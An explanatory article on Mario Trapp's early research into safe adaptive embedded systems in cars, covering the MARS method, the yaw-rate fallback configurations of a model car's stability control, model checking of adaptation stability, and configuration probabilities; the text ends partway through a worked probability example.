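# Mario Trapp's early research on the safety of adaptive embedded systems

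## The problem: cars that reconfigure themselves

Mario Trapp is a computer scientist who directs the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS in Munich, where he works on the safety of machines such as automated cars. His early research, which began to appear in 2003, dealt with adaptive embedded systems. An embedded system is a computer built into a device to control some part of it. Schneider, Schuele and Trapp wrote in *Verifying the Adaptation Behavior of Embedded Systems* (2006) that a modern car had about one hundred of them, for tasks such as antilock braking and cruise control. An embedded system is adaptive if it changes its own algorithms, parameters or components while running, for instance when a sensor fails or the driving situation changes. Trapp wanted engineers to be able to predict, before building the car, how such a system would behave as a whole.

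Adler, Schaefer and colleagues (2007), in *From Model-Based Design to Formal Verification of Adaptive Embedded Systems*, introduce the subject with a fault in vehicle stability control. The best-known system of this kind is the electronic stability program (ESP), which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from spinning. To do so it needs the yaw rate, the speed at which the car turns about its vertical axis. Normally a sensor measures it. If that sensor fails, the system can approximate the yaw rate from the steering angle and the vehicle speed. In the simplest textbook version, for a car with speed *v*, front-wheel angle *δ* and distance *L* between the axles:

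yaw rate ≈ *v* · tan(*δ*) / *L*

The formula holds only when the car goes where its front wheels point, which it does not do in a skid, the situation ESP is meant to prevent. The substitute value therefore has the same name and unit as the measured one but is useful in a narrower range of conditions, and the parts of the system that use it may have to change how they work in response.

A component is one unit of an adaptive system, for example the one that computes the yaw rate (the papers also say "service" or "module"). A configuration is one of the predefined ways a component can do its job. In *Model-Based Development of an Adaptive Vehicle Stability Control System*, Adler, Schaefer and Schuele (2008) describe a small stability system whose yaw-rate component can read the sensor or calculate the yaw rate from the steering angle, the wheel speeds or the car's sideways acceleration. They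 judged all of these good enough for correcting the yaw rate. However, their test vehicle was a 1:5 scale remote-controlled car, and to keep things simple their correction function dealt only with driving straight ahead, so the judgement does not carry over to a production car in a bend.

Sometimes no substitute is good enough. The same model car has a traction control function, which holds back the throttle when the rear wheels slip. If the system cannot determine the slip, the function falls back on a cruder rule that needs only the driver's throttle command and opens the throttle very cautiously. The car still pulls away, but less briskly. Engineers call it graceful degradation when a function keeps running at lower quality after a fault instead of shutting down.

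### Why not simply fit a second sensor?

Safety engineers traditionally handled a failed part by switching off the affected system or by relying on redundancy. Redundancy means having more than one way to obtain the same value or perform the same function, usually by installing the hardware twice.

Adler, Schaefer and Schuele explain why neither switching off a component nor duplicating hardware suits a car. A single software component typically contributes to several functions that have to keep operating, such as braking and steering, so switching it off disables more than one of them. Duplicate hardware is usually too expensive for a mass-market product, and it doesn't help with errors that affect both copies in the same way. For example, an acceleration sensor on a car driving up or down a hill picks up part of the pull of gravity and reports a wrong value, and a second sensor of the same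 type in the same place would report the same wrong value. Calculating the acceleration from speed and yaw rate avoids this error because it uses a different physical principle.

Trapp, Adler and colleagues (2007), in *Runtime Adaptation in Safety-Critical Automotive Systems*, turned this into a general argument about cost. A car's wheel-speed, steering-angle and acceleration sensors each serve their own function, but their readings are physically related, so software can often reconstruct a missing value from the others. An adaptive system uses this implicit redundancy to keep functions running as long as possible without "expensive explicit redundancy channels". They also stress survivability, meaning that critical functions keep working even when others are impaired.

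Schneider and colleagues make a second cost argument in their 2006 paper, and it has little to do with faults. A device needs only a few of its functions at any given moment, so a system that adapts to current needs can use fewer resources. In their example, a building's system should use motion detectors to detect people in a dark room because a camera is useless there.

It is hard to say how much money this saves, because the argument is qualitative and extra engineering work offsets some of the saving on hardware. Adler, Schneider and Trapp (2007), looking back on several years of applying the technique, called specifying adaptation and analysing its effects on safety "very complex and error prone". In a 2010 paper, they described a trade-off between availability and cost, which seems fairer. A manufacturer who chooses adaptation over a duplicate sensor accepts somewhat lower-quality data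 after a fault and pays for extra analysis beforehand.

### Chain reactions

Trapp and his co-authors raised the main objection to adaptation themselves. They wrote in their 2007 paper on automotive systems that unconstrained adaptation can produce emergent, unpredictable behaviour, which makes it unusable where safety is at stake. Adaptation is hard to make safe because engineers establish a car's safety before it goes on the road, but the car adapts while driving, in response to faults that may arrive in any order.

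Trapp later described the regulatory side of the problem in *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (2015), the thesis for his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship. Existing safety standards required engineers to specify a system completely and show that it behaved deterministically before they could certify it. Trapp reads IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, as prohibiting dynamic reconfiguration altogether. Yet Adler, Schaefer and colleagues wrote in 2007 that adaptation was already state of the art in antilock brakes, stability control and adaptive cruise control.

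The behaviour is hard to predict because components depend on one another. Schneider and colleagues give a small example from a building, where one component detects whether a room is occupied and another controls the lights. When the camera fails, the first component switches to motion detectors. These can miss a person who sits still and reads, so the light control has to adapt as well, by waiting longer before it turns the lights off. If the dimmer then breaks, the lamp component can only switch the lamps on and off, and the light control, which had been adjusting the brightness, has to change to a simpler procedure. The effect of the camera failure follows the data from the sensor towards the lamp, but the effect of the dimmer failure travels back from the lamp to the component that commands it, so an engineer who followed only the flow of data would miss the second dependency.

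Each of these changes can set off another. Schneider and colleagues report that in real applications it is "not unusual" for one sensor fault to trigger a chain of adaptations that influences more than 80% of the services, citing Trapp's doctoral thesis, *Modeling the adaptation behavior of adaptive embedded systems* (2005). The figure deserves some caution because they name no system and give no count of faults. It also covers all services that a fault influences, and a service can be influenced without failing. Still, they drew the conclusion that an engineer could not trace the consequences by hand, and that would hold even if the share were far lower.

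Checking every configuration separately does not solve the problem either. The number of configurations can grow exponentially with the number of components, and chain reactions introduce kinds of design error that a non-adaptive system does not have. Schneider and colleagues name two of them.

The first is an inconsistent configuration, in which each component's state makes sense by itself but the combination does not. Adler, Schaefer and Schuele took care to rule out one such configuration in their stability system. In a steady turn, a car's sideways acceleration is roughly its speed multiplied by its yaw rate. One component can therefore calculate the yaw rate by dividing the acceleration by the speed, and another can calculate the acceleration by multiplying the yaw rate by the speed. Each is a reasonable fallback, but if the components use both at once, each computes its output from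 the other's. Both calculations rely on the same equation, so any matching pair of values satisfies them. The components would go on delivering plausible numbers that aren't based on a measurement of either quantity.

The second error is endless adaptation, where the components keep triggering each other and never settle. In a constructed example with the same two components, suppose that the yaw-rate sensor has failed and the yaw rate can only be obtained from a measured sideways acceleration. The car is on a slope, where the acceleration sensor is unreliable, so the acceleration component is designed to calculate its value from the yaw rate whenever one is available. When it switches to that calculation, the yaw-rate component loses the measured acceleration it needs and shuts down. Without a yaw rate, the acceleration component returns to its sensor. The yaw-rate component then has a usable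 input again and restarts, and the cycle repeats, although neither the road nor the sensors have changed. This could happen even if two developers had each written a sensible component.

Errors like these are also hard to see in a program. In Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 3* (2022), Trapp writes that programmers usually implement adaptation as flags inside nested if-then-else statements, mixed in with the ordinary functions. He adds that one would not even know which configurations the system has without laborious reverse engineering. He wrote this seventeen years after the thesis, and evidently thought the practice persisted.

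### What earlier frameworks did

Others had built embedded systems that reconfigure themselves before Trapp did. Schneider and colleagues review several earlier projects and criticize the field as a whole for concentrating on frameworks that carry out the adaptation and neglecting to analyze it.

Schneider and colleagues describe DepAuDE as a project that let developers specify what a system does separately from what happens when part of it fails. It supplied reusable versions of well-known strategies for handling failures, such as watchdogs, which detect that a program has stopped responding, and voters, which compare several results and pick one. Containment units, which Cobleigh, Osterweil, Wise and Lerner proposed in 2002, are closer to Trapp's topic. A containment unit continuously monitors the quality of a functional unit and tries to switch to an alternative variant if the quality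 falls below the requirement. Schneider and colleagues considered this, too, a way to implement adaptation that lacked concepts for modelling or analysing it.

They criticize RoSES (Robust Self-Configuring Embedded Systems), a project at Carnegie Mellon University, more strongly. They write that RoSES left all configuration decisions to the system, which spared the developer from planning the reconfiguration but led to behaviour that "can hardly be analyzed".

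The RoSES researchers left the decision to the system so that no one would have to design each fallback by hand. Nace and Koopman (2000) observed that graceful degradation typically meant re-implementing a system for a number of fallback configurations chosen in advance. They proposed borrowing instead from product families, in which a manufacturer sells related models with similar architectures and components at different prices and levels of performance. A system that reconfigures itself automatically could lose a part, move to another point in the same family, and keep running as something like a cheaper model.

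RoSES also included modelling. Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, set out to model how a system sheds non-critical features while preserving the critical ones, and Schneider and colleagues themselves cite a later RoSES paper with "scalable analysis" in its title. The charge that the project "does not consider the modeling of dynamic adaptation" is therefore too broad, though a narrower version holds up better. The RoSES work concerned what a system could still do after a given set of failures, whereas Trapp's group wanted to know how the system reaches that state: which component switches first, which others follow, and whether the switching ever stops.

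Schneider and colleagues also wrote in 2006 that they knew of no previous work on formally verifying adaptation behaviour, but they had overlooked some. Two years later Adler, Schaefer and Schuele called it an active area of research and cited papers from 2004 and 2005. They were more careful in claiming novelty, saying that the other groups took a specification of the adaptation for granted, whereas the behaviour of an entire system as complex as ESP can hardly be specified directly. Engineers first needed a way to build up that specification piece by piece.

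### Trapp's thesis and the Bosch ESP

Trapp had taken on this task in Kaiserslautern. His first paper on the subject, Trapp, Schürmann and Tetteroo's *Service-based Development of Dynamically Reconfiguring Embedded Systems*, appeared in February 2003, and two more with Bernd Schürmann followed that year. He received his doctorate from the Technical University of Kaiserslautern in 2005. According to the Fraunhofer IKS profile *Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Mario Trapp*, he joined the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE), in the same city, in 2005 as head of a department for safety-critical software, led its Embedded Systems division from 2009 to 2017, completed his habilitation in 2016, and moved to Munich at the start of 2018.

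In the thesis, Trapp accepted that frameworks for carrying out adaptation already existed, but he argued that engineers lacked a method for specifying the adaptation behaviour, meaning which configurations a system takes on, when, and with what effect on its other components. He proposed attaching a description of quality to the data that components exchange, so that all the information a component needs for its own adaptation is available at its own interface. Developers could then specify components one at a time and reuse them, and a computer could analyse and simulate the connected system.

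Trapp applied the method at Robert Bosch GmbH while the ESP was being developed. According to Schneider and colleagues, the Bosch system already reconfigured itself, and the modelling concepts were used to derive an abstract model of how it adapted, which then became the input for the ESP's own reconfiguration framework. In his thesis, Trapp also states that the "elementary concepts" of the approach became part of the ESP development process. He offers this as evidence that the approach is practical and has advantages over development without an explicit model.

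If this account is accurate, it is strong evidence, because few doctoral projects change how a large supplier develops a safety-critical product. But the account is Trapp's own. He also co-wrote the 2006 paper, which cites his own three papers from 2003 for the Bosch system. The phrase "elementary concepts" is also vague, and could mean the full method or little more than labelling signals with their quality.

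## How a component decides which configuration to use

Trapp's quality descriptions record how the sender obtained a signal's value and how good that value is. Each component receives this information at its own interface, so its developer does not need to know which sensor has failed elsewhere in the car or which other components have already reacted.

Ordinary control software leaves this information out. In their paper for the *1st Workshop on Model-driven Software Adaptation* (2007), Adler, Schneider and Trapp write that most developers of such software do not know they are building an adaptive system. A component may switch to a rougher calculation while the components that use its output carry on as before. They report that this often leads to serious failures that engineers can hardly trace to a cause.

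Many frameworks of the time instead coordinated the components through a central controller, which had information about all of them and triggered each change. Adler, Schaefer and Schuele object that even a minor change to one component might then force engineers to redesign the controller. Quality descriptions avoid this problem, although Trapp did not rule out central control altogether. Schneider and colleagues mention that where purely local choices give a poor overall result, developers can add "global segments", which influence how a whole group of components adapts.

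Trapp and others developed the method over several years. Trapp set it out in the 2005 thesis, and the 2006 paper with Schneider and Schuele summarizes it. By 2007 it was called MARS, short for Methodologies and Architectures for Runtime Adaptive Systems, and Trapp and colleagues described it for cars that year. Rasmus Adler, who worked with Trapp at Fraunhofer IESE, is the first author of both the formal definition published in 2007 and the 2008 paper on the model car. Trapp did not co-write either.

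### Modes and attributes

In 2007, Adler and colleagues rejected the simplest way to describe a signal's quality, a single number such as the relative error of its value, because it makes no sense for many signals. The signal "the room is occupied" is either true or false, so it has no relative error. A single number would also not show what kind of error to expect, and the receiving component needs that information.

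Trapp therefore divided the description into two levels. The first is the mode, which names the method that produced the value. A developer who knows the method also knows its typical weaknesses. The second is a set of attributes specific to that mode, which measure how good the value is within it.

Schneider and colleagues use the building example again. If the occupancy signal has the mode "motion", the sender detected only movement. This mode has one attribute, the reaction point *r*, which runs from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5. At 0 the sensor responds only to movements of the body, at 1 to movements of the arms and legs, and at 2 even to facial expressions. The developer of the light control learns from the mode that a lack of detected movement does not prove the room is empty, and from *r* how likely the sensor is to have missed someone.

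In 2008, Adler, Schaefer and Schuele arranged the quality descriptions in a tree. At the top, a value is either available or unavailable, and the branches below "available" become more specific. For example, lateral (sideways) acceleration splits into values from a sensor and values calculated from the yaw rate. The calculated values are wrong when the car slips. A component that can use either kind requires only lateral acceleration in general, while a more demanding one requires a specific kind. Software can then check whether connected components are compatible, much as a compiler checks data types. Engineers can also add an old component without quality information by giving all its signals the most general type and refining them later. The three authors report annotating existing industrial models in this way.

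### Guards, priorities and influence rules

Quality information sometimes has to travel in the opposite direction to the data, as with the broken dimmer in the building example. MARS therefore labels each connection as "input" or "output" for the direction of the data, and as "required" or "provided" for the direction of the quality description. The brightness value that the light control sends to the lamp is an output whose quality is required.

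Each configuration consists of an algorithm, a guard, a priority and one or more influence rules. The guard is a condition on the required quality descriptions, and the component may use the configuration only while the guard is true. If several guards are true at once, the configuration with the highest priority wins. Written as a formula, with the guards *g*₁, *g*₂, … in order of priority and *q* standing for all the required quality descriptions:

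active configuration = the smallest *j* for which *g*ⱼ(*q*) is true

The last configuration is "off", and its guard is always true, so the formula always gives an answer.

Schneider and colleagues' occupancy component uses the camera image when one is available. Otherwise it uses a transponder signal, and without that it uses the motion detectors, provided that *r* is greater than 0. If none of these is available, it switches off.

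Influence rules then set the quality of the output. When the component uses motion detectors with *r* above 1, it labels its output as true occupancy detection, because such sensitive detectors rarely miss anyone. Otherwise it labels the output "motion" and passes *r* on so that the next component can evaluate the quality.

A configuration can also have adaptive parameters, which change gradually where a switch to another algorithm would be too coarse. In the motion configuration, such a parameter determines how long the sensor must stay quiet before the component declares the room empty:

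delay = round((2 − *r*)/2 × 600)

This gives 600 for *r* = 0, 300 for *r* = 1 and 0 for *r* = 2, so a sensor that detects facial expressions needs no waiting time. Because the guard excludes *r* = 0, the longest possible delay is 450, for *r* = 0.5. Schneider and colleagues give no unit, but if they meant seconds, 450 would be seven and a half minutes.

Components apply these rules repeatedly while the system operates. In the 2007 formal version, each component uses the quality descriptions that the others sent in the previous cycle. A change therefore spreads by one component per cycle and takes about ten cycles to pass through a chain of ten.

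### The yaw-rate component, step by step

The yaw-rate component of the model car shows how these parts work together. It receives eight signals: the yaw-rate sensor, four wheel speeds, the steering angle, the lateral acceleration and the speed of the car. Adler, Schaefer and Schuele gave it six configurations, in this order of priority:

| Priority | Configuration | Guard | Quality of the output |
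|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measured | Yaw-rate sensor works | Sensor-based |
| 2 | Steering-based | Steering angle available, and car speed derived from the wheels with a low probability of slip | Steering-based |
| 3 | Front-wheel-based | Both front wheel speeds and the steering angle available | Front-wheel-based |
| 4 | Rear-wheel-based | Both rear wheel speeds available | Rear-wheel-based |
| 5 | Lateral-acceleration-based | Lateral acceleration measured, and car speed derived either from the longitudinal acceleration or from the wheels with a low probability of slip | Lateral-acceleration-based |
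| 6 | Off | Always true | Unavailable |

While everything works, the first guard is true and the component passes on the sensor's reading. Suppose the yaw-rate sensor fails and its signal becomes "unavailable". The first guard is then false, so the component tests the second. If the steering angle is available and the wheels hardly slip because the road is dry, the second guard is true. The component then calculates the yaw rate from steering angle and speed and labels it "steering-based". The guards of the next two configurations are also true, but those configurations have lower priority.

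Then the car reaches an icy stretch, the probability of slip rises from low to high, and the second guard becomes false. A spinning wheel turns faster than the car moves, so a speed derived from it is too high, and the calculated yaw rate would be too high by the same proportion. The third guard is still true, so the component switches to the front wheels and the label changes to "front-wheel-based". In a bend, the outer wheel covers more ground than the inner one, so the component can use the difference between their speeds to calculate how fast the car is turning.

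This last step may be reasonable, even though slip has just ruled out one calculation and the replacement also uses wheel speeds, with a guard that does not check for slip. The model car's traction control deals with slip at the rear wheels, and when those spin during acceleration, the front wheels keep rolling normally. Under hard braking, however, the front wheels can lock, and the guard would then allow a calculation based on misleading speeds. Model checking also showed that in the first design this configuration never lasted longer than one cycle.

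If the car then loses a front wheel sensor, the component turns to the rear wheels. There the calculation is simpler because the rear wheels do not steer. In its textbook form, with *w* as the distance between the two wheels, it is:

yaw rate ≈ (speed of right wheel − speed of left wheel) / *w*

If a rear wheel sensor fails too, only the lateral acceleration is left. The component divides it by the car's speed, which has to come from the longitudinal acceleration because the probability of slip is still high. Without a suitable speed, the component switches off and labels its output "unavailable".

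The slides for *Model-Based Development of an Adaptive Vehicle Stability Control System* (2008) reach the fifth configuration more directly. They make six of the eight signals unavailable at once, leaving only a measured lateral acceleration and a wheel-based speed with low slip. The first four guards are then false, so the component selects the fifth configuration, whose guard is true. The example explains the mechanism well, but it could hardly happen in a car, since a wheel-based speed can't be derived without any of the four wheel speeds.

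The component's interface accepts any kind of lateral acceleration, but the fifth guard lets the component calculate a yaw rate from the signal only if a sensor measured it. This prevents the circular calculation described earlier, because the acceleration component can derive its own value from the yaw rate. The quality description shows which method the acceleration component used, so the developer can exclude this case with a single condition.

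Such a condition prevents only loops that are visible in the label. The label names the last method a sender used, but not the source of that method's inputs. Suppose the speed component corrected the longitudinal acceleration for the car's rotation using the yaw rate. Its output would still carry the label for a speed derived from longitudinal acceleration, the fifth guard would accept it, and the yaw rate would again depend on itself. An engineer can find a loop like this only by looking at several components together. The strict guard also doesn't prevent the endless switching described earlier, in which the yaw-rate component keeps shutting down because it rejects an acceleration that no sensor measured.

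### Too many combinations

With local rules, the developer of a single component doesn't have to think about the whole system, but somebody still has to judge it. If each of *n* components has *k* configurations, the system has up to *k*ⁿ combinations. The model car has 28 components with 70 configurations between them, which allows up to 78 billion combinations (2¹⁴ × 3¹⁴, if half the components have two configurations and half have three).

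A production system is far larger. According to Adler's 2013 doctoral thesis, the ESP has more than 10⁷² possible system configurations. A system of 120 components with four configurations each would exceed that number. The count includes many combinations that guards and physics rule out, but nobody could go through even a tiny fraction of them by hand.

Adler's thesis, *A model-based approach for exploring the space of adaptation behaviors* (2013), treats configuration as a problem of choice. Each system configuration costs something to build and offers different features, so a manufacturer wants the set with the best balance of utility and cost. Adler's method uses a computer to identify all the reasonable configurations, then selects among them using a model of the system's surroundings. According to Adler, earlier methods could find some valid configurations but not the best set.

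Three years earlier, Adler and Trapp had worked on a different remedy with Ina Schaefer and Arnd Poetzsch-Heffter. *Component-based modeling and verification of dynamic adaptation in safety-critical embedded systems* (Adler, Schaefer and colleagues, 2010) describes how to group several components into a larger, hierarchical component. The group may have many internal combinations, but only a small number of hierarchical configurations are visible from outside. Engineers who use the group in a bigger system have to consider only those configurations, and they can repeat the grouping at the next level up.

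The following example is constructed from the model car's three control functions. Traction control, the steering limiter and the yaw-rate corrector each have a full version, a fallback and "off", which makes 27 combinations. An engineer could group them into one component with three configurations: "full" if all three functions run their full version (1 combination), "reduced" if none is off but at least one uses its fallback (7), and "incomplete" if at least one is off (19). The rest of the car then has to handle only 3 cases instead of 27.

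Grouping components saves more work in larger systems. Nine components with three configurations each have 19,683 combinations. If the components are divided into three such groups, an engineer would examine 27 combinations within each group and 27 combinations of the groups, 108 in all.

Grouping hides information. In the example, a component outside the group can detect that something is running in reduced form, but not whether it is traction control or the yaw-rate corrector. If the difference affects that component, the engineer has to choose finer configurations and loses some of the benefit of grouping. Good boundaries may also be hard to find in a car. Adler, Schaefer and Schuele point out that most vehicle functions overlap because they share components, so a group that suits one function may cut across another.

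### What the method takes for granted

MARS can adapt to a fault only after something has detected it. A guard checks a signal's quality description, not the value itself. If a yaw-rate sensor gets stuck at a plausible number and no diagnostic program detects the fault, the signal stays labelled as measured, and the component stays in its first configuration even though it has five others. Similarly, the second guard is only as good as the estimate of how likely the wheels are to slip.

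The quality descriptions also have to be accurate, and a small mistake in the rules people write to produce them can mislead every component downstream. The 2006 paper inadvertently includes such a mistake. Its influence rule labels the output of the motion detectors as true occupancy detection when *r* is greater than 1, but the program printed later in the paper does so whenever *r* is greater than 0. Under the program's version, a crude sensor with *r* = 0.5 would be treated as reliable, and the light control would switch off the lights without waiting, even if the person reading quietly was still in the room.

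The adaptation model also does not contain the calculations themselves. It specifies when the car may derive the yaw rate from the steering angle, but not how accurate the result is or whether the value jumps when the car switches calculations. Adler, Schaefer and Schuele mention additional techniques for blending smoothly from one calculation to the next. They left the link between a configuration and its underlying function to future work.

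Engineers have to foresee every configuration. Adler, Schneider and Trapp call this "constrained adaptation" because the system chooses a configuration while driving, but only according to a complete specification written during development. Adler's thesis explains that engineers can assure the safety of a system in advance only if they can predict its adaptation, which requires them to define its configurations beforehand. As a result, the system cannot generate a new response to a situation that nobody foresaw, a limitation of fixed rules that Trapp later criticized. It may switch a component off although a usable calculation exists, or select a configuration whose guard is true in conditions its developer never considered.

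## Checking the adaptation before the system is built

Engineers usually look for design errors by simulating or testing a system, running it through some of the situations that might arise. Schneider and colleagues argued that adaptive systems had become too complex for this to be enough. They used model checking, in which a program examines every state a model can reach and determines whether a stated property holds. If it doesn't, the program can output a counterexample, a sequence of adaptations that violates the property. An engineer can then replay this sequence in a simulator to find the mistake.

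### Turning the rules into a checkable model

A model that included every speed and steering angle would be far too large to check in this way. The 2006 translation therefore leaves out the calculations and keeps only the quality descriptions and configurations. Each component becomes a small program. The program for the occupancy component, for example, receives the information that a camera image is available, but not the image. It tests the guards in order of priority, then outputs the component's current configuration and the label for its outgoing signal. The programs for all components run in step, one cycle at a time.

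The sensors are outside the model, so the checker lets their labels change in any way at any time, which covers faults that occur in any order.

In *Verification of Adaptive Embedded Systems*, Schüle (2007) describes the result as a graph. (The English papers spell the name Schuele.) The nodes are configurations, the edges are adaptations, and a path is a sequence of adaptations. For the model car, the graph has about 5 × 10¹⁸ reachable states, far more than the 78 billion combinations of configurations, because a state also includes the labels on the signals. A computer going through a billion states per second would need about 160 years.

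The checker avoids this by handling whole sets of states at once. It stores each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a diagram of yes-or-no questions that can stay small even for an enormous set if the set's members follow a regular pattern. To find all reachable states, it starts with the initial ones, adds every state the system can reach from them in one step, and repeats this with the enlarged set until it stops growing.

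### Properties that every adaptive system should have

Adler, Schaefer and Schuele checked each component of the model car for four properties that make sense for almost any adaptive system. In the formulas, *c* is the component's current configuration. A means "on every path from here", E means "on at least one path from here", G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment".

| Property | Meaning | Formula |
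|---|---|---|
| Liveness | A component that is off can always come back on | AG(*c* = off → EF *c* ≠ off) |
| Reachability | Whatever has happened so far, the component can still get to each of its configurations | AG(EF *c* = config₁ ∧ … ∧ EF *c* = configₙ) |
| Safety | The component is always in one of its defined configurations | AG(*c* = config₁ ∨ … ∨ *c* = configₙ) |
| Persistence | Each configuration can last as long as conditions allow | EF EG *c* = config₁ ∧ … ∧ EF EG *c* = configₙ |

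Liveness and reachability only concern what is possible. If a component's only sensor burns out, the component stays off until someone repairs the car. Liveness can still hold, because in the model the sensor's label can change back to "available" at any time. A liveness violation would mean the rules themselves keep the component off even when all its inputs are fine.

"Safety" is a logician's term here and does not mean that the car is safe. The property should hold almost automatically, since "off" is always allowed when nothing else is. It also applies to each component separately, so it can't exclude the circular calculation of yaw rate and sideways acceleration described earlier. An engineer would need a further formula that mentions both components, for instance (a constructed example):

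¬EF EG(*c*_yaw = acceleration-based ∧ *c*_acceleration = yaw-based)

This means that the two components can never get locked into calculating from each other.

Adler, Schaefer and Schuele did write some formulas specific to their car. One of them concerns the function that limits the steering angle at high speed:

AG((steering input available ∧ steering servo available) → *c*_steering ≠ off)

If this formula holds, no chain reaction elsewhere in the car can switch off the steering function while the minimum hardware works. The researchers checked similar formulas for the other control functions. These formulas are more informative about graceful degradation than the generic properties because they connect the state of the hardware to a function the driver needs.

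### Does the switching ever stop?

A chain reaction is harmless if it ends. Stability is the property that reconfiguration comes to rest once the inputs stop changing. In their 2007 paper, Adler and colleagues wrote it as:

AG(G φ_in → FG φ_so)

Here φ_in is true at a given moment if the inputs keep their values for the next time step, and φ_so is true if the state variables and outputs keep theirs. So the formula means that if the inputs stop changing for good, the system eventually stops changing too.

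Adler and colleagues' slides for that paper give another example of the endless switching described earlier. The yaw-rate and car-speed components keep changing their calculations in response to each other, even though the inputs stay the same.

Standard model checking can verify stability, but it is slow. It has to compute the set of states from which the system is certain to settle, using two nested calculations. The outer one improves its estimate of the set step by step, and the inner one has to start again after each step.

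The 2007 method avoids the nesting by changing the graph. It deletes every step in which an input changes, and every step in which nothing changes at all. Only steps in which the system reconfigures itself under constant inputs remain. A system that settles soon runs out of such steps, so its path ends, whereas a system that never settles has an infinite path. The checker can therefore calculate two sets:

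*R* = all states that the original system can reach

*U* = all states from which an infinite path starts in the reduced graph

The system is stable exactly when *R* and *U* have no state in common. Neither calculation depends on the other, so neither has to start again. If the system is unstable, the checker can stop as soon as it reaches a state in *U*.

Adler and colleagues illustrate this with five states. The system starts in *s*₀, moves to *s*₁ and then to *s*₂, where it stays. Under constant input, *s*₃ and *s*₄ would alternate forever, but the system can't reach them from *s*₀. So *R* = {*s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂} and *U* = {*s*₃, *s*₄}. These sets don't overlap, so the system is stable despite the loop.

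Even a stable system may keep reconfiguring for the whole journey if its inputs never stop changing, for example because a loose connector makes a sensor's label flicker between "available" and "unavailable". Adler and colleagues point out that an embedded system has to settle within a bounded number of steps. A finite model without infinite paths must have such a bound, but an engineer still needs to know whether it is three cycles or three hundred, and the check only shows whether the system is stable.

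### Three experiments

Schneider, Schuele and Trapp tried model checking in 2006 on a small building system with an alarm, a light control and occupancy detection. Each component had up to five configurations. A year later, Adler, Schaefer, Schuele and Vecchié modelled a building system with a separate lamp component and compared the two ways of checking stability. In 2008, Adler, Schaefer and Schuele reported results for the vehicle stability control system of the 1:5 scale model car.

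| | Building, 2006 | Building, 2007 | Model car, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 components | 4 components, 108 variables | 28 components, 70 configurations |
| Reachable states | Not given | about 1.5 × 10²⁰ | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| General checks | 23 specifications in under 2 seconds | under 1 second per generic specification | 151 properties in under 3 minutes |
| Stability, standard method | Not given | 130 seconds | not finished after an hour |
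| Stability, 2007 method | Not yet available | under 1 second | 1,723 seconds |

For the building, the new method needed 9 rounds of calculation instead of 39. Adler and colleagues also found that constructing the graph took about one second without the ordinary calculations, but 92 seconds when they included them to check five functional properties.

The model car has about a thirtieth as many reachable states as the 2007 building, yet its stability check took more than a thousand times as long. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how hard a system is to check. BDDs work well when the states follow a simple pattern, and the car's densely connected components probably make the pattern more complicated.

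The 151 properties are of only four kinds. Judging by the published totals and averages, there were 27 formulas each for liveness, reachability and safety, and 70 for persistence, one for each configuration. Checking the 27 liveness formulas took 84 seconds, of which a single formula took 71.5.

The persistence check showed that the yaw-rate component's front-wheel configuration never lasted longer than one cycle. Interactions with other components always made the guard of the steering-based configuration true again in the next cycle, and that configuration has higher priority. The car could therefore hardly use the front-wheel configuration as a fallback. Adler, Schaefer and Schuele thought this might not be a safety problem, which seems right as long as the steering-based value is good enough. But it would have been difficult to spot by reading the component's own rules, where the front-wheel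 configuration looks usable.

They present the car as evidence that the approach is feasible for "large real-world examples". This somewhat overstates the result, since the car was remote-controlled and had only three simplified functions. A stability check of the model car already took almost half an hour, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same check would finish for a production system such as Bosch's ESP, which has vastly more configurations.

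Carmakers also became interested in such checks. Fritzsch, Schmid (who worked at BMW) and Wagner reported on verifying a vehicle control system in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020). They too wrote that simulation and systematic testing had reached their limits. This supports the choice of model checking but doesn't show that the industry adopted MARS.

### Leaving out what a property does not need

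Most properties depend on only part of the system. In *Slicing for Model Reduction in Adaptive Embedded Systems Development*, Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter (2008) used this to shrink the models before checking them. Their method starts with the variables in the formula that expresses the property and follows the connections backwards, keeping whatever can influence those variables and deleting the rest. It can delete only whole components, or also delete individual variables inside the components that remain. If the formula concerns only adaptation, the method can also delete the ordinary calculations.

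They tested this on the vehicle stability control system, and Adler and colleagues presented the measurements at a workshop in March 2008. The finest reduction cut the model from 232 variables to 38 on average. The average time to check a generic property fell from 9.22 to 1.49 seconds, and the average for formulas about keeping a control function from switching off fell from 263.35 to 11.90 seconds. Calculating the reduction took less than a tenth of a second.

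Smaller models were not always faster to check. A coarser reduction left 112 variables, but the control-function checks took only 9.57 seconds. According to Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter, this was because the larger model happened to have a compact BDD, which nobody could have predicted.

Removing the wrong part of a model could make a false property appear true. To guard against this, the group's tool generates a proof for each reduction that the smaller model preserves the property, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks the proof (Schaefer, 2007, *From Model-Based Development to Formal Verification of Adaptive Embedded Systems*).

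For a property that must hold on all paths, the proof only has to show that the smaller model can do everything the original can, even if it can also do more. Anything that holds on all paths of the smaller model then holds on all paths of the original. But if the property requires that some path exists, that path might be one that only the smaller model has. Liveness, reachability and persistence all contain such a requirement, so for them the two models have to match in both directions.

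These reductions don't help with checking stability, because stability concerns every component at once. Adler, Schaefer and Schuele give this as the main reason checking stability took so much longer than checking the other 151 properties together.

### How likely is each configuration?

Model checking can show that a component may switch off, but not how likely this is. Trapp co-wrote several papers on this question. One of them, *Determining Configuration Probabilities of Safety-Critical Adaptive Systems* (Adler, Förster and Trapp, 2007), describes how to calculate the probability of each configuration from the model that engineers have already built.

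Their method turns the adaptation model into a fault tree, combined with Markov chains. A fault tree traces an event, such as "the yaw-rate component is off", back to the failures that can cause it and links them with "and" and "or". Engineers supply the failure rates of the sensors and actuators, and an algorithm based on BDDs calculates the result. Because a component always takes the usable configuration with the highest priority, the quantity it needs is:

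P(configuration *j*) = P(*g*ⱼ is true and all guards before it are false)

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a yaw-rate component that has a sensor and one substitute calculation. The sensor fails with a probability of 0.001 and the substitute with a probability of 0.01, independently of each other:

- measured: 1 − 0.001 = 0.999
- substitute: 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099
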